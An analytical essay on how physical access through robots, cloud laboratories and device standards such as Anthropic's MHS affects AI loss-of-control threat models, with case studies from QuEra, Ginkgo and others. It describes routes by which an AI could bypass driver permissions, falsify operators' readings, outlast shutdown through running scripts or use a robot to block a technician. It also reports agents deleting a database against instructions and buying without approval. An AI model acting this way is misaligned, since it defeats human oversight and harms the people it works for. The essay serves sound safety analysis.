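# Robots, Cloud Laboratories and Industrial Controls as Starting Affordances of an AI System

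## What physical access means in a loss-of-control threat model

In AI safety, loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Researchers who study how this could happen build threat models, which are step-by-step accounts of how a system gets from some starting point to a harmful outcome. Every threat model has to assume something about what the system can reach at the start. It may assume only digital tools, or it may also assume physical access, which means that the system can reach machines and materials through automated laboratories, robots, the control systems of power plants and factories, or accounts that let it order goods and hire people.

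The same AI model could start from either of two positions. In the first, it has a web browser and can run code. In the second, it also has an automated chemistry laboratory and a robot arm. Does this physical access open new routes to loss of control, or does it only make existing routes quicker, easier or harder to stop?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause a civilisational disaster, describes the potential for consequential external action as the result of combining capability, autonomy and access. On this account, capability alone gives a model no physical power, so identical models can carry different risks in different settings. Even a model limited to a browser or a text interface has indirect physical influence when people, including some who work in laboratories, act on its recommendations.

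### Terms for what a system can reach

The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI (2025), which sets out how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, describes risk modelling as a structured process for specifying the pathways through which a risk might occur. It notes that this is often called "threat modelling", but avoids that term only because it has a narrower meaning in cybersecurity. The broader meaning matters for the laboratory and the robot arm because the dispute is about which pathways exist.

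A system's capabilities are the things it is able to do, and its affordances are the things in its surroundings that let it do them. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey et al., 2024) defines affordances as the "environmental resources and opportunities for influencing the world" available to a system. Its usual example is internet access, but it also mentions robotic actuators. An actuator is any device that turns a signal into physical action, such as a motor, valve, heater or pump. A physical affordance, then, is one that a system can use to move, make, heat, mix or deliver something material.

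The *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, adopts this definition and adds two terms. A permission is an authorisation that sets what a system may do with its affordances. A system with access to a social media site might be allowed to read posts but not publish them. It might also have permission to publish but no access to the site, and so be unable to use that permission. In a laboratory, a robot arm might be able to reach every shelf in the room but be permitted only to carry plates from the incubator to the microscope.

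Stix and colleagues use "deployment context" to mean an AI system's intended use together with its particular environment. A system that transcribes old documents for an army and one that helps the same army select targets share an environment, but only the targeting system works in what they call a high-stakes context. They prefer to start from context, affordances and permissions because researchers have not agreed on which capabilities would be enough to cause loss of control, or at what level. People can already check whether a model has access to a laboratory.

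Documents differ in how they use "capability" and "affordance". *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a governance framework for AI agents, treats an agent's components and design as its affordances and counts executing code as a capability, whereas Apollo would split code execution into the skill and the access. The Code of Practice lists physical systems under both capabilities ("capabilities to control physical systems") and affordances (access to physical systems, including critical infrastructure). Listing them under both is sensible because a model may have either the knowledge to run a distillation or the glassware without having the other.

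A starting position, in these terms, is the set of affordances and permissions that a system has when a threat scenario begins.

### What counts as losing control

Definitions of loss of control differ more on the outcome than on the start. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with guidance from over 100 experts, reserves the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The Code of Practice uses a broader definition, which covers risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" and does not mention whether they regain it.

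In 2025, an AI coding system deleted an entire production database after its user had explicitly told it to change nothing. Under a literal reading of the Code, this is loss of control, because the user could not reliably direct the system. Under the Report's definition it is not, because regaining control was simple. Stix and colleagues, who make this comparison, doubt that the drafters of the Code meant to include such cases. The Code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale, and the loss of one database meets neither condition.

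They were working from the Report's 2025 wording, "no clear path to regaining control", and complained that it left unclear whether a case counts if recovery is possible but ruinously expensive. Under the 2026 text, such a case counts, although the 2026 Report's glossary still has the old wording. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) finds that neither the EU Code nor California's SB 53, a law that requires leading developers to publish safety frameworks, defines loss of control completely enough to guide consistent oversight.

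Apollo's answer is to grade the outcomes by severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). Stix and colleagues distinguish three degrees:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. Its upper limit is about $1.4 billion of economic damage, an inflation-adjusted version of the $1 billion at which a US government risk assessment treats a cyberattack on data as a national-level event.
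- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult to contain, but people can contain it, perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent. Human extinction is the main case.

The deleted database is a deviation. So is a case in which a user asked OpenAI's agent Operator only to find the cheapest option, and the agent bought it without asking. Apollo does not regard deviations as loss of control proper.

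Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies. They found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions of loss of control and either narrated the events leading to an outcome or argued in detail how an AI system could cause it. Only 12 of the 40 described the outcome concretely enough to estimate its economic cost. Four of these end in human extinction, two in an engineered pandemic and two in the disruption of critical infrastructure. The remaining four are a large war, a cybersecurity incident, an economic disruption and a case of mass manipulation. The four extinction scenarios are classed as strict loss of control, the other eight as bounded, and none as deviation.

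Several of these outcomes are material, but the review does not show that physical access matters a great deal. It sorts scenarios by how they end, because the mechanisms leading there were too tangled to classify consistently. A pandemic is therefore classified the same way whether the AI system began with a laboratory or persuaded someone else to use one. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that extinction may be over-represented because its cost is easy to calculate. They also lacked separate data on persistence, so they used the same dollar estimate for both severity and persistence, although persistence is where machines and materials would probably make the most difference.

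They define persistence as having two parts, the difficulty of keeping the AI system from doing further harm and the difficulty of interrupting the harmful process it has already started. If that process is purely digital, switching off the system and its copies will often resolve both. But a pathogen keeps spreading after every copy of the model is gone. People would then have full control of the AI system, by either official definition, and still be unable to stop the pathogen.

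*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This covers people's control over the things they care about, such as the food supply, as well as over software. Disruption alone can therefore count as loss of control, even if no AI system gains any. The definition is a useful reminder that people can lose control of a physical process while still controlling the computer. But it is poorly suited to singling out AI takeover because it is so broad. As the paper acknowledges, losses of control in this sense have been possible for a long time.

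### From a model's output to a material change

Physical channels differ enormously in their hardware, but a model's output travels through the same links in all of them:

model output → software interface → controller → actuator → material change → sensor reading

Suppose the model in the laboratory tries to heat a flask to 60 °C. Its output is only text, perhaps a line naming the hotplate and the temperature. A software interface checks that the line is well formed and that the model has permission to use the hotplate, then translates it into a command the device accepts. The controller, a small computer or circuit inside the device, compares the target with the present temperature and switches the power on or off to reduce the difference. The heating element, which is the actuator, warms the liquid, which may then react. A thermometer sends the new temperature to the controller, and through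 the interface to the model.

There are two closed loops here, meaning that in each one a system acts, measures the result and uses the measurement to choose its next action. In the fast loop, the controller repeatedly corrects the temperature without input from the model. In the slow loop, the model reads the result and decides what to try next. A model can therefore direct a physical process even if it reacts too slowly to control it from moment to moment, because the controller makes the fast corrections.

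Each link is also a point where something can fail or someone can intervene. Permissions mostly take effect at the software interface, so they restrict only the commands that pass through it. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in AI systems with bodies, points out that an attacker who compromises the actuator level can alter or bypass a valid command, so that the machine does something other than what the model ordered. An AI system that has broken into the controller can do the same, and the interface's permissions no longer restrict it.

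An interlock works at a lower level, blocking a dangerous physical state whatever command arrives. A thermal fuse, for instance, has no network connection and melts at 90 °C, cutting the current to the hotplate. Brakes and emergency-stop circuits serve a similar purpose on robots. *From bits to atoms* warns that some of these safeguards depend on programmable or networked components, which an intruder can tamper with.

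*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of models that act through machines, observes that robots can also do irreversible damage even when every movement executes correctly. For example, an arm can precisely pour the wrong reagent. The survey defines "intervention authority" as who or what can modify, reject or replace an action. It recommends that designers state who holds this authority and whether intervention is physically feasible. An operator can freeze the arm with an emergency stop, but this will not separate two liquids that have already mixed.

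People can stand in for almost any of these links. Sharkey and colleagues list monitors, "and the people looking at them", among the physical interfaces of an AI system, alongside robotic actuators. If a technician reads the model's advice and turns the dial by hand, the technician serves as both interface and controller. This is how the browser-only model acts on the flask. But a technician may ask what the mixture is for, refuse, or mention it to a colleague. Giving a model its own laboratory removes these human links, and with them a check that people may not have thought of as a safeguard.

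The human counterpart to this chain is a working loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention, which Chin and colleagues argue people need to stay in control of anything. An AI system with access to a plant's equipment could break that loop by disabling the shut-off valve. It could also leave the valve alone and falsify the readings on the operators' screens, so that operators who could still intervene would see no reason to.

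### Granted access, acquired access and the test for a distinct pathway

Physical access is granted if people gave it to the AI system on purpose, and acquired if the system obtained it later by intrusion, payment, persuasion or deception. If a model tricks a laboratory manager into opening an account for it, that access is acquired, even though the manager opened the account willingly.

Sharkey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of capability. Absolute capabilities are what a system could do given any affordances, contextual capabilities are what it can do now with the affordances it has, and reachable capabilities are what it could do after using those affordances to get more. A language model that cannot add two six-digit numbers but can browse to an online calculator has addition as a reachable capability. Giving a model a laboratory expands its contextual capabilities, while a laboratory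 that it could hire or break into expands only its reachable ones. They also describe a dangerous system that can only talk to researchers through a single terminal. If it is persuasive enough, it may talk them into giving it internet access, so its reachable capabilities include what it could do online even before it has that access.

Other writers on loss of control tend to mention granted and acquired access together. A briefing from the House of Lords Library, the research service of the upper house of the UK parliament, refers to an AI that "was given or gained control over" weapons or financial systems. Apollo's "state of vulnerability", in which loss of control needs only a trigger, likewise covers access that a system already has or could independently acquire. Grouping the two is reasonable when deciding whether a danger exists at all, but it obscures the difficulty of acquiring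 access. An intrusion can fail, a supplier can ask for identification, and each attempt takes time and leaves traces. A system that has been granted access avoids these obstacles. However, its owners know about that access and can monitor it, which they can't do if the system gains access to a laboratory they have never heard of.

Two further terms depend on how hard it would be to acquire physical access later. A distinct pathway is a route to loss of control that needs physical access at the start, because the system could not acquire it later in time to complete the route. A shortcut is physical access that makes an outcome faster, more likely or less visible, when digital access could also have led to that outcome. The test is whether a system that started without a laboratory could still get access to one before the opportunity closes. Suppose a plan needs one week of laboratory work,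 and people would notice and step in after a month. If the system could get into somebody else's laboratory within ten days, having its own is a shortcut. If getting in would take three months, the plan is a distinct pathway. Nobody knows such figures in advance, so in practice the answer is a probability, and any estimate of the difference between two starting positions has to account for that.

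The "shortcut" category is not necessarily harmless, because a shortcut that saves two weeks can remove the time in which somebody would have noticed the problem. The Code of Practice lists high velocity, the chance that a risk materialises faster than people can mitigate it, among the features that contribute to a systemic risk, along with difficulty of reversal.

Whether a channel is a shortcut or a distinct pathway also depends on the outcome. If the outcome is possession of some chemical, the robot arm and the laboratory are probably shortcuts, as long as a browser-only model can find a supplier or contract laboratory willing to accept its order. If the outcome is surviving a shutdown, and a technician is on the way to the server room to cut the power by hand, a robot already in the room and under the model's command might obstruct the technician. A browser-only model cannot have a robot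 delivered in the next ten minutes, so the robot opens a distinct pathway, unless the model could break into another machine in the room or the technician can cut the power from somewhere else. When an outcome takes years, as setting up machines that can keep running without human labour presumably would, initial access may matter little because the system has time to acquire what it lacked.

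## How a language model is connected to a machine

The software interface between an AI system and a machine affects how quickly the system could acquire access to the machine and determines how much access the model has. If the interface only reports a heater's temperature, the model can't heat anything, however capable it is, until someone adds a command for setting the temperature.

Writing this software used to take so long that most models were not connected to most equipment. Each instrument has its own programming interface, the set of commands that other software can send it, and these interfaces are often incompatible. One machine may accept only Python code while another needs Java, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic previews MHS standard for AI agents that operate machines* (2026) explains. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, estimates that a laboratory or factory typically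 needs weeks or months to connect its hardware.

Common standards for instruments already existed, such as SiLA 2 for laboratories and OPC UA for industry, but their designers had conventional workflow software in mind. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*, an essay on the elmerdata.ai blog, points out that such software can react to measurements but picks from actions fixed before the run. A language model chooses its actions as it goes, and it may never have used the machine before.

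### The Model Hardware Standard

On 27 August 2026, Anthropic opened a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), a specification that lets AI agents operate physical devices. The standard began as a collaboration with Janelia Research Campus, a biology research centre in the United States. Anthropic offered the preview to selected laboratories and manufacturers and plans to make the standard open source.

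The central piece is the driver, a program that translates between a computer and a device. An MHS driver reduces the device's functions to simple commands such as "read", which gets a value like the current temperature, and "write", which sets one. A model allowed only to read could still cause harm. The elmerdata essay warns that a "read" command may start a new measurement, which can use up material or expose a specimen.

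The driver also describes the device in a standard format, so that agents and other devices can find it over a network. This process, called discovery, removes the need for a separate translator between each pair of machines. Arco Bast, the Janelia scientist whose microscope software was the starting point for MHS, said that any device using MHS can communicate with anything else that uses it (Buntz, 2026, *Anthropic wants Claude to run life sciences R&D*).

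An agent that has found a device still has to know how to use it. Some of the facts it needs, such as the weight of a robot arm, may exist only in a paper manual or an operator's memory. The user writes these into the driver in ordinary language or answers an agent's questions about the equipment. The driver then generates a reference file listing what the device measures, what an agent can adjust and which safety limits the driver will enforce. For example, the maker of a heavy robot arm could limit its speed and angles. TNW's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* notes that such a file may count as a safety component under the EU's Machinery Regulation, which takes full effect on 20 January 2027.

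The agent can then control the device through the Model Context Protocol, an existing standard through which models use software tools. It can also type instructions at the command line or write code files for the computer to run. Fortune's *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI with universal standard for scientists* (2026) reports that MHS works with other companies' models and open-source models as well as with Claude.

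Safety limits given in a prompt work only if the model complies with them. In *I gave Claude a laser*, an experimental physicist connected Claude to a laser diode, a power supply and a power meter, and tested whether it would follow such limits. MHS instead enforces its limits in the driver, so a command for too much laser power fails whatever the model's reasoning for sending it. QLab, a quantum research group at the University of Maryland, describes a similar arrangement for ion-trap experiments, in which software checks a language model's commands against the hardware's bounds before executing them.

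Limits in the driver are safer than limits in a prompt, but they work only if somebody has written the right number into it. An agent might also bypass them by sending commands through the manufacturer's original interface, if that is still reachable on the network. When the preview opened, outsiders could not check how MHS deals with this, because Anthropic had not published the specification or a written security model, as noze's *Model Hardware Standard*, a technical review from that week, observed.

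### Why the agent writes a script

Language models are slow compared with much of the machinery they might control. A model may need several seconds to process a sensor reading, while the feedback loop that steadies a precision laser makes corrections within microseconds. If a model had to approve each correction, the laser would become unstable almost immediately.

The agent can get around this by writing a program in advance. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude adjusted a laser, checked through a camera how the beam had moved, and repeated this until it had learned the effect of its adjustments. It then wrote a deterministic script, which always responds to the same readings in the same way. A single command ran the script, which aligned the laser without any further reasoning by the model.

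The script adds a layer between the fast and slow loops of the heated flask. It supervises the device's own controller over seconds, and the model revises the script over hours.

Overseers can read a script before it runs, which they can't do with a model's future decisions. But switching off the model no longer stops the machine, because the script keeps running. A monitor that watches only the model's output will also record only one command when the device carries out hundreds of movements.

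### QuEra's laser

The most detailed results come from QuEra, a company that builds quantum computers controlled by lasers. Each laser has to hold an extremely precise frequency. Vibration or a change in temperature can shift the laser off that frequency, and it may then settle at a wrong one where it looks stable. An expert needed 5 to 10 minutes to correct this, plus the drive to the laboratory if the laser shifted at night.

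QuEra gave Claude control of a test rig worth about $700,000, within limits that engineers had set. According to noze, the work cycled through four roles, each filled by a fresh instance of Claude. One instance proposed an improvement to the recovery script, another wrote it, a third ran it on the live laser, and a fourth read the log and decided what to change. After hundreds of cycles overnight, Claude had replaced a fixed sequence of steps with a decision tree. The new script reads the instruments first, and if the frequency has barely moved, it adjusts only one or two controls.

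QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026) describes a test with seven kinds of disturbance and 100 timed trials of each. The script received no information about what had gone wrong. It recovered the laser in 695 of the 700 trials (99.3%), taking between 0.9 and 5.4 seconds for the milder faults and roughly 10 to 14 seconds for the hardest. In the other five trials, the script correctly reported the failure, which QuEra traces to a condition of the rig. The laser also lost its frequency spontaneously 43 times during the pilot and recovered automatically each time.

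The improvement over a human expert's time is well documented, but the improvement over earlier automation is less certain. QuEra already had a recovery script that four specialists had written by hand. According to noze's summary of the case study that accompanied Anthropic's announcement, this script worked 58% of the time and took about 150 seconds. Neither QuEra's post nor its press release gives the 58% figure. QuEra (2026) says the script took two to three weeks to write, while the case study says several months. The increase from 58% to 99.3% should be treated with caution because the old and new scripts may not have faced the same faults.

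The 99.3% figure is for a script running without a model. During development, engineers set the scope and reviewed every step, and a laser specialist stopped Claude more than once from pursuing results that looked right but were wrong. Claude could not diagnose faults in the physical hardware. It often waited for confirmation before any action it judged even slightly risky, so some experiments sat idle all night when nobody was there to answer.

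QuEra then had Claude tune the laser with the model still in the loop. The laser has twelve settings that affect one another, and a specialist usually adjusts them by eye. Claude worked on them unattended for 16 hours and reduced the error it was trying to minimise from 15.7 to 1.55 millivolts. To check that Claude had not merely improved that one number, QuEra measured the noise on a separate instrument that Claude had been unable to influence. Claude's settings performed as well as the specialist's across the measured range and better near 220 kHz, where they suppressed a source of noise that the specialist's usual instruments did not show. At a second wavelength, Claude found suitable settings from scratch in one night, which QuEra says normally takes weeks.

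### Dose-response curves and foaming samples

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used MHS for dose-response experiments, which measure how a substance's effect changes with its concentration. A robot dilutes the substance in steps, and a plate reader measures each dilution. The team had to connect a liquid handler, a robot arm, a plate reader and cameras across three computers with incompatible interfaces. Writing the drivers and coordination software took about eight hours, compared with several weeks for a typical vendor setup.

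The plate reader had no programming interface, so its driver had to use the on-screen controls meant for a person. Anthropic says MHS does not yet work with hardware that lacks a programming interface. The plate reader example suggests that this limitation is less serious than it sounds, at least for machines that people operate from a computer screen.

Before the experiment, the researchers tested six fault conditions:

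- a missing plate
- a rotated plate
- a busy plate reader
- a disconnected camera
- an unreachable device
- an active emergency stop

The system blocked all six faults before anything moved. This is the right kind of test, but six is a small sample, and none of the faults involved an agent trying to bypass a restriction.

The researchers tested the system with a coloured dye in place of a drug. The highest concentrations saturated the reader, and the resulting curve fitted the data poorly. Without human intervention, the agent discarded the plate, lowered the top concentration from 200 to 100 micrograms per millilitre and ran the experiment again, this time with a good fit. The researchers had designed the system to make this decision. They reported that experiments ran about three times faster with it. The elmerdata essay objects that their account does not explain how they set limits on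 the agent's discretion, such as how many plates it could use. The device's safety limits cannot replace these, because an agent can use up an irreplaceable sample while every machine stays within its permitted range.

Researchers at the biotechnology company Genentech asked Claude to find the best speeds for transferring water and a thick protein solution with a liquid handler. Claude arrived at about 140 microlitres per second for water and 10 for the protein solution, which Genentech's experts considered reasonable. It also recovered without help when the machine failed to pick up a pipette tip.

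The protein solution then foamed, and the machine returned an error because bubbles distort the volume a pipette draws and interfere with the sensor that detects the liquid's surface. Claude treated this as a software fault and retried in the same well with different parameters, which stirred the liquid and made more bubbles. The researchers had to explain that the problem was physical and that Claude should move to a clean well and mix less. Claude did so for the rest of the run, and the lesson was added to a set of reusable instructions.

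Retrying makes sense after many software errors because a failed command usually leaves the software unchanged, but each attempt in the well changed the liquid. Anthropic attributes such limits to Claude learning about the physical world through text and images, and concludes that its physical and spatial reasoning still needs expert oversight.

### Project Fetch

The MHS pilots took place in laboratories with experts at hand. Anthropic had already studied what happens when people without robotics experience, and later a model by itself, try to operate an unfamiliar machine. In the first phase, in August 2025, it randomly divided eight of its researchers into two teams of four (Anthropic, *Project Fetch*, 2025). Each team had one day to get a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball, and only one team could use Claude.

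The teams first steered the robot with the manufacturer's controller. They then had to connect their own computers to it, get data from its camera and its lidar (a sensor that maps the surroundings with laser light), and write their own program to steer it. Finally, they had to program the robot to find and retrieve the ball by itself.

The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the team without it completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its greatest advantage was in connecting to the robot, which could be done in several ways, some of them described incorrectly online. The team without Claude discarded the easiest method, still had no connection by lunch and needed a hint from the organisers. Once connected to the camera, however, the team without Claude was faster at writing a control program and at tracking the robot's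 position.

This was one experiment with two small teams. Anthropic acknowledges that the participants used Claude every day at work, so losing it may have disoriented them and widened the gap.

The team with Claude also nearly caused an accident when it told its robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than five metres away. The robot carried out the command correctly, and the organiser had to grab it and switch it off.

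Before the first phase of *Project Fetch*, Anthropic checked whether Claude Opus 4.1, its model at the time, could do the tasks alone, but it got stuck trying to connect to the robot. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated the test with Opus 4.7 in three trials. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, entered the first prompt, and approved the model's commands and each move to the next task, but otherwise left the work to the model.

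| | Team without Claude | Team with Claude | Opus 4.7 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tasks that both teams completed | 361 min | 181 min | 9 min 35 s |
| All five tasks compared | not completed | 264 min | 12 min 7 s |
| Lines of code written | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |

On the four shared tasks, Opus 4.7 was almost 19 times faster than the team with Claude and nearly 38 times faster than the team without Claude. These figures mostly measure how fast the model could get an unfamiliar machine working. None of the tasks required it to develop low-level control of the robot's movements.

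The model still failed to retrieve the ball. Its program could move the robot behind the ball and knock it towards the starting point, but with too little control to get it there. With some practice, people using the hand controller could nudge the ball back, because they noticed when it went off course and adjusted the next push.

A script can make up for the model's slowness only if the model understands the process well enough to write the corrections in advance. QuEra's laser was probably easier to understand, since its instruments gave exact readings and Claude could repeat the experiment hundreds of times overnight. Claude may soon be able to control the ball precisely. A researcher with more robotics experience programmed the full task, and Ilie and colleagues thought it very likely that the Claude models of June 2026 could do so with more time and supporting software.

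### What a list of granted devices leaves out

Suppose a laboratory's records list a liquid handler and a plate reader as the machines its AI system may use, but the same network connects a centrifuge and another research group's robot arm. When a specialist needed weeks to connect each machine, the records were a fair guide to what the system could operate, but they are much less reliable if an agent can find the other machines, read their reference files and start using them the same day.

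One of the MHS pilots shows how this could begin without any bad intent. Tetsuwan Scientific, a laboratory automation company, combined MHS with its own software. A scientist can ask for a sample to be spun at a certain speed without naming a centrifuge, and the software searches the network for a suitable machine. When a camera detected bubbles in a tube during one run, the system looked for other connected devices and found a centrifuge that could remove the bubbles.

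The system could not move the tube to the centrifuge itself. It had to message a human operator, who carried the tube there and back. The elmerdata essay points out that Anthropic's version of the story leaves this out. A machine on the network may also require a password, sit behind a firewall or have nothing loaded in it. Faster integration removes none of these obstacles. The published pilots did not test whether an agent would try to use a device outside its assignment.

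A record of an AI system's starting affordances would be more accurate if it listed every device the model's computer can reach over the network, including those nobody meant it to use, along with who holds each password and what materials are loaded. In a threat model, the time needed to acquire a device includes the time needed to connect it. Cutting the connection time from weeks to hours turns some pathways that seem distinct into shortcuts, but only where the machine is already installed and the other obstacles are small.

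## Automated laboratories

Most experiments need several machines, the right materials and a way to measure the result, so a model usually needs more than a connection to one device. An automated laboratory links its machines so that a sample can go from a dispenser to an incubator to a plate reader without anyone carrying it. A cloud laboratory is an automated laboratory that customers operate remotely through software. The Effective Altruism Forum post *no there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology* quotes the official definition from the US government's framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA. Under that definition, a cloud laboratory is highly automated, has diverse equipment for analysis and synthesis across the life sciences, and runs experiments that users specify in software.

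Machines ran experiments in a closed loop before anyone connected a language model to a laboratory. Adam, a "robot scientist" whose discoveries were published in 2009, formed hypotheses about yeast metabolism and tested them with its own equipment. Researchers then confirmed its conclusions by hand. Its successor, Eve (2015), used statistics and machine learning to decide which compounds to pursue as drugs. *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories*, a review of the field, credits the two with setting the template for later systems. Their builders designed each for one kind of problem. A language model, by contrast, can take a request in ordinary language, read the literature and suggest an ingredient that nobody had listed.

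### One experiment from request to result

In February 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company with a cloud laboratory in Boston, announced that the model GPT-5 had used the laboratory to make a protein more cheaply. The method was cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture containing the machinery of broken-up bacteria instead of in living cells. The test protein glows green, so a machine can tell from the brightness how much of it a mixture has made. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe the process in enough detail to follow one plate through it:

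1. People set the goal and list the available ingredients with their prices. GPT-5 designs a plate of 384 small wells, choosing the ingredients for 78 mixtures and putting each mixture in four wells. The other wells hold controls and samples of known concentration.
2. Software checks the design and rejects it if it breaks a rule.
3. The team selects designs from those that passed. In some rounds a language model scored them first, and in others the choice was random.
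4. Code turns the design into a run on Catalyst, the software that controls Ginkgo's machines. Ginkgo's staff wrote the underlying protocols, and GPT-5 supplies only the contents of the wells.
5. Staff prepare the ingredients and load them, along with empty plates.
6. Robots fill the wells. A first reading confirms that the bacterial extract went in, and the plate then incubates for about 20 hours while staff monitor the equipment remotely.
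7. A plate reader measures the brightness of each well, and software converts it into an amount of protein.
8. The results go back to GPT-5, which writes a laboratory notebook entry and designs the next plates.

Two of these points stop a run by default, because the design must pass the software check and staff must load the ingredients before the robots can dispense them. At the other points, the run stops only if somebody notices a problem and intervenes.

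The software check used Pydantic, a programming library that tests whether data has a required form. It covered the plate layout, the controls, the number of copies of each mixture, the permitted volumes and the availability of each ingredient. The team asked GPT-5 for twice as many designs as it needed because some would fail.

Only two of the 480 plates that GPT-5 designed had fundamental flaws, and the team found both after the plates had run. In one, GPT-5 had tried to override the required volume of a buffer to make room for other ingredients, so the wells received too much liquid. In the other, a unit error in GPT-5's code left only two sugars in every well. Smith and colleagues present the check as a filter for scientific validity, but it was much better at catching designs that the machines could not carry out than designs that were pointless but could still be run, such as the plate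 of sugars.

### The 40% reduction in cost

The experiment ran for six rounds over six months. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports a total of more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates. Smith and colleagues attribute 480 of those plates, with 29,527 mixtures, to GPT-5's six rounds of designs.

| Round | Plates | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | GPT-5 began with no example mixtures or earlier results. Staff altered ingredients that dispensed unevenly or formed solids. |
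| 2 | 32 | GPT-5 received the results of the first round. |
| 3 | 64 | Staff had begun to buy ingredients that GPT-5 suggested. |
| 4 | 48 | Staff improved the DNA template and the bacterial extract. GPT-5 gained internet access, data analysis tools, fuller measurements and the paper that described the previous best mixture. |
| 5 | 62 | The approach stayed much the same. |
| 6 | 128 | The team graded GPT-5's reasoning against a rubric that human experts had written. |

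The previous best came from Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford University. Its mixture cost $1,676 per litre and produced about 2.4 grams of protein per litre, or $698 per gram. The cheapest mixture from the GPT-5 project reduced the cost per gram by 40%, to $422. It produced 3.04 grams per litre, 27% more than Jewett's mixture, so a litre must have cost about $1,283, or 23% less.

It is hard to tell how much of this GPT-5 achieved. The new mixture used less of the bacterial extract and the DNA template, which made up over 90% of the cost of Jewett's mixture. But Ginkgo's standard workflow dispensed both in fixed amounts, so people probably made that saving. GPT-5's own choices show more clearly in the cost of the remaining ingredients, which fell from $60 to $26 per gram of protein. The higher yield also has mixed causes. Results jumped in the fourth round, when GPT-5 received its new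 tools and the Stanford paper, but staff had improved the extract and the template just before that round.

The comparison also used Stanford's published figures rather than a side-by-side test of the two mixtures. Both yields come from small tubes, and Ginkgo's staff filled and tested the project's tubes by hand. In the robots' 384-well plates, the $422-per-gram mixture produced only 0.29 grams per litre, against roughly 0.25 for Stanford's. Another of the project's mixtures reached 0.72 grams per litre in the plates and cost $430 per gram in tubes.

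Still, GPT-5 suggested several of the ingredients that had made Stanford's mixture cheap before it had seen the Stanford paper. Jewett called the work "a pretty big deal" in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. But GPT-5 and Ginkgo's staff achieved the 40% together, and on one protein. When the team tried one of the better mixtures on twelve other proteins, it detected nine, only six of them in large enough amounts to see with a standard laboratory test.

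### AutoDNA and AutoLabs

GPT-5 chose what went into a plate, within protocols that people had written. AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, leaves much more to its language models. *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes six agents that divide the work. One plans the procedure, and three others search the literature, propose improvements and track supplies. The fifth writes the code that operates the instruments, and the sixth runs that code and validates the results.

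The code-writing agent uses technical documentation to determine what each instrument can do, which lets AutoDNA change a procedure while the laboratory is busy. When three users submitted experiments at once and two of the experiments needed the same heater, the agent rewrote the code to use another instrument that could hold the same temperature. It also detected that it had left out a transfer step, without which the machines would have heated and measured empty wells.

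In the largest demonstration, a user asked AutoDNA to store a 46-character sentence in DNA and later to read it back. The planning agent devised a code that spread the sentence over 78 short strands, and the laboratory made, stored and sequenced the strands and recovered the text exactly. This took 25 instruments, 9,365 hardware steps and 162.9 hours. According to the 2025 account, people only had to replenish supplies. Nature published a later version in 2026. In a commentary on that version, *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, Turner (2026) writes that people also built and configured the laboratory, prepared the reagents, dealt with a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results.

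The strands were only eight letters long, and errors accumulate as strands get longer. In its synthesis tests, AutoDNA added each letter successfully about 97.7% of the time, so about 83% of eight-letter strands came out complete. At the same rate, only about 10% of hundred-letter strands would be complete.

AutoLabs, from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States, covers a smaller part of the process. It turns a chemist's description of an experiment into instructions for Big Kahuna, a robot that mixes, heats and stirs samples. According to PNNL's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (2026), this can otherwise take a scientist and an engineer weeks, because they have to combine the scientist's knowledge of the experiment with the engineer's knowledge of the robot.

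*AutoLabs* (Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 agent configurations on five experiments, ten times each, and compared the resulting procedures with ones that people had written. Models trained to reason step by step worked out quantities far more accurately, reducing the error by more than 85% on complex experiments. The weaker models made errors such as treating a 1% solution of a chemical as the pure chemical. Even the reasoning models dated from early 2025, so the error rates are probably out of date.

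AutoLabs gives its agents the robot's constraints in a prompt, but Panapitiya and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee compliance, and the model could lose track of its instructions in long conversations. They therefore added a step in which the model reviews its own procedure. Rule-based code then writes the file for the robot, and a person verifies the procedure before it runs.

R&D World, a trade publication, reports that an expert engineer working with AutoLabs did not notice that stirring commands were missing and that a stray delay had disabled a timed experiment. When non-experts answered the system's questions, the procedures were less accurate than when AutoLabs used its own judgement. The physical robot fully executed two of the five experiments. PNNL's statement that AutoLabs succeeded "in every instance" refers to translating the descriptions into steps.

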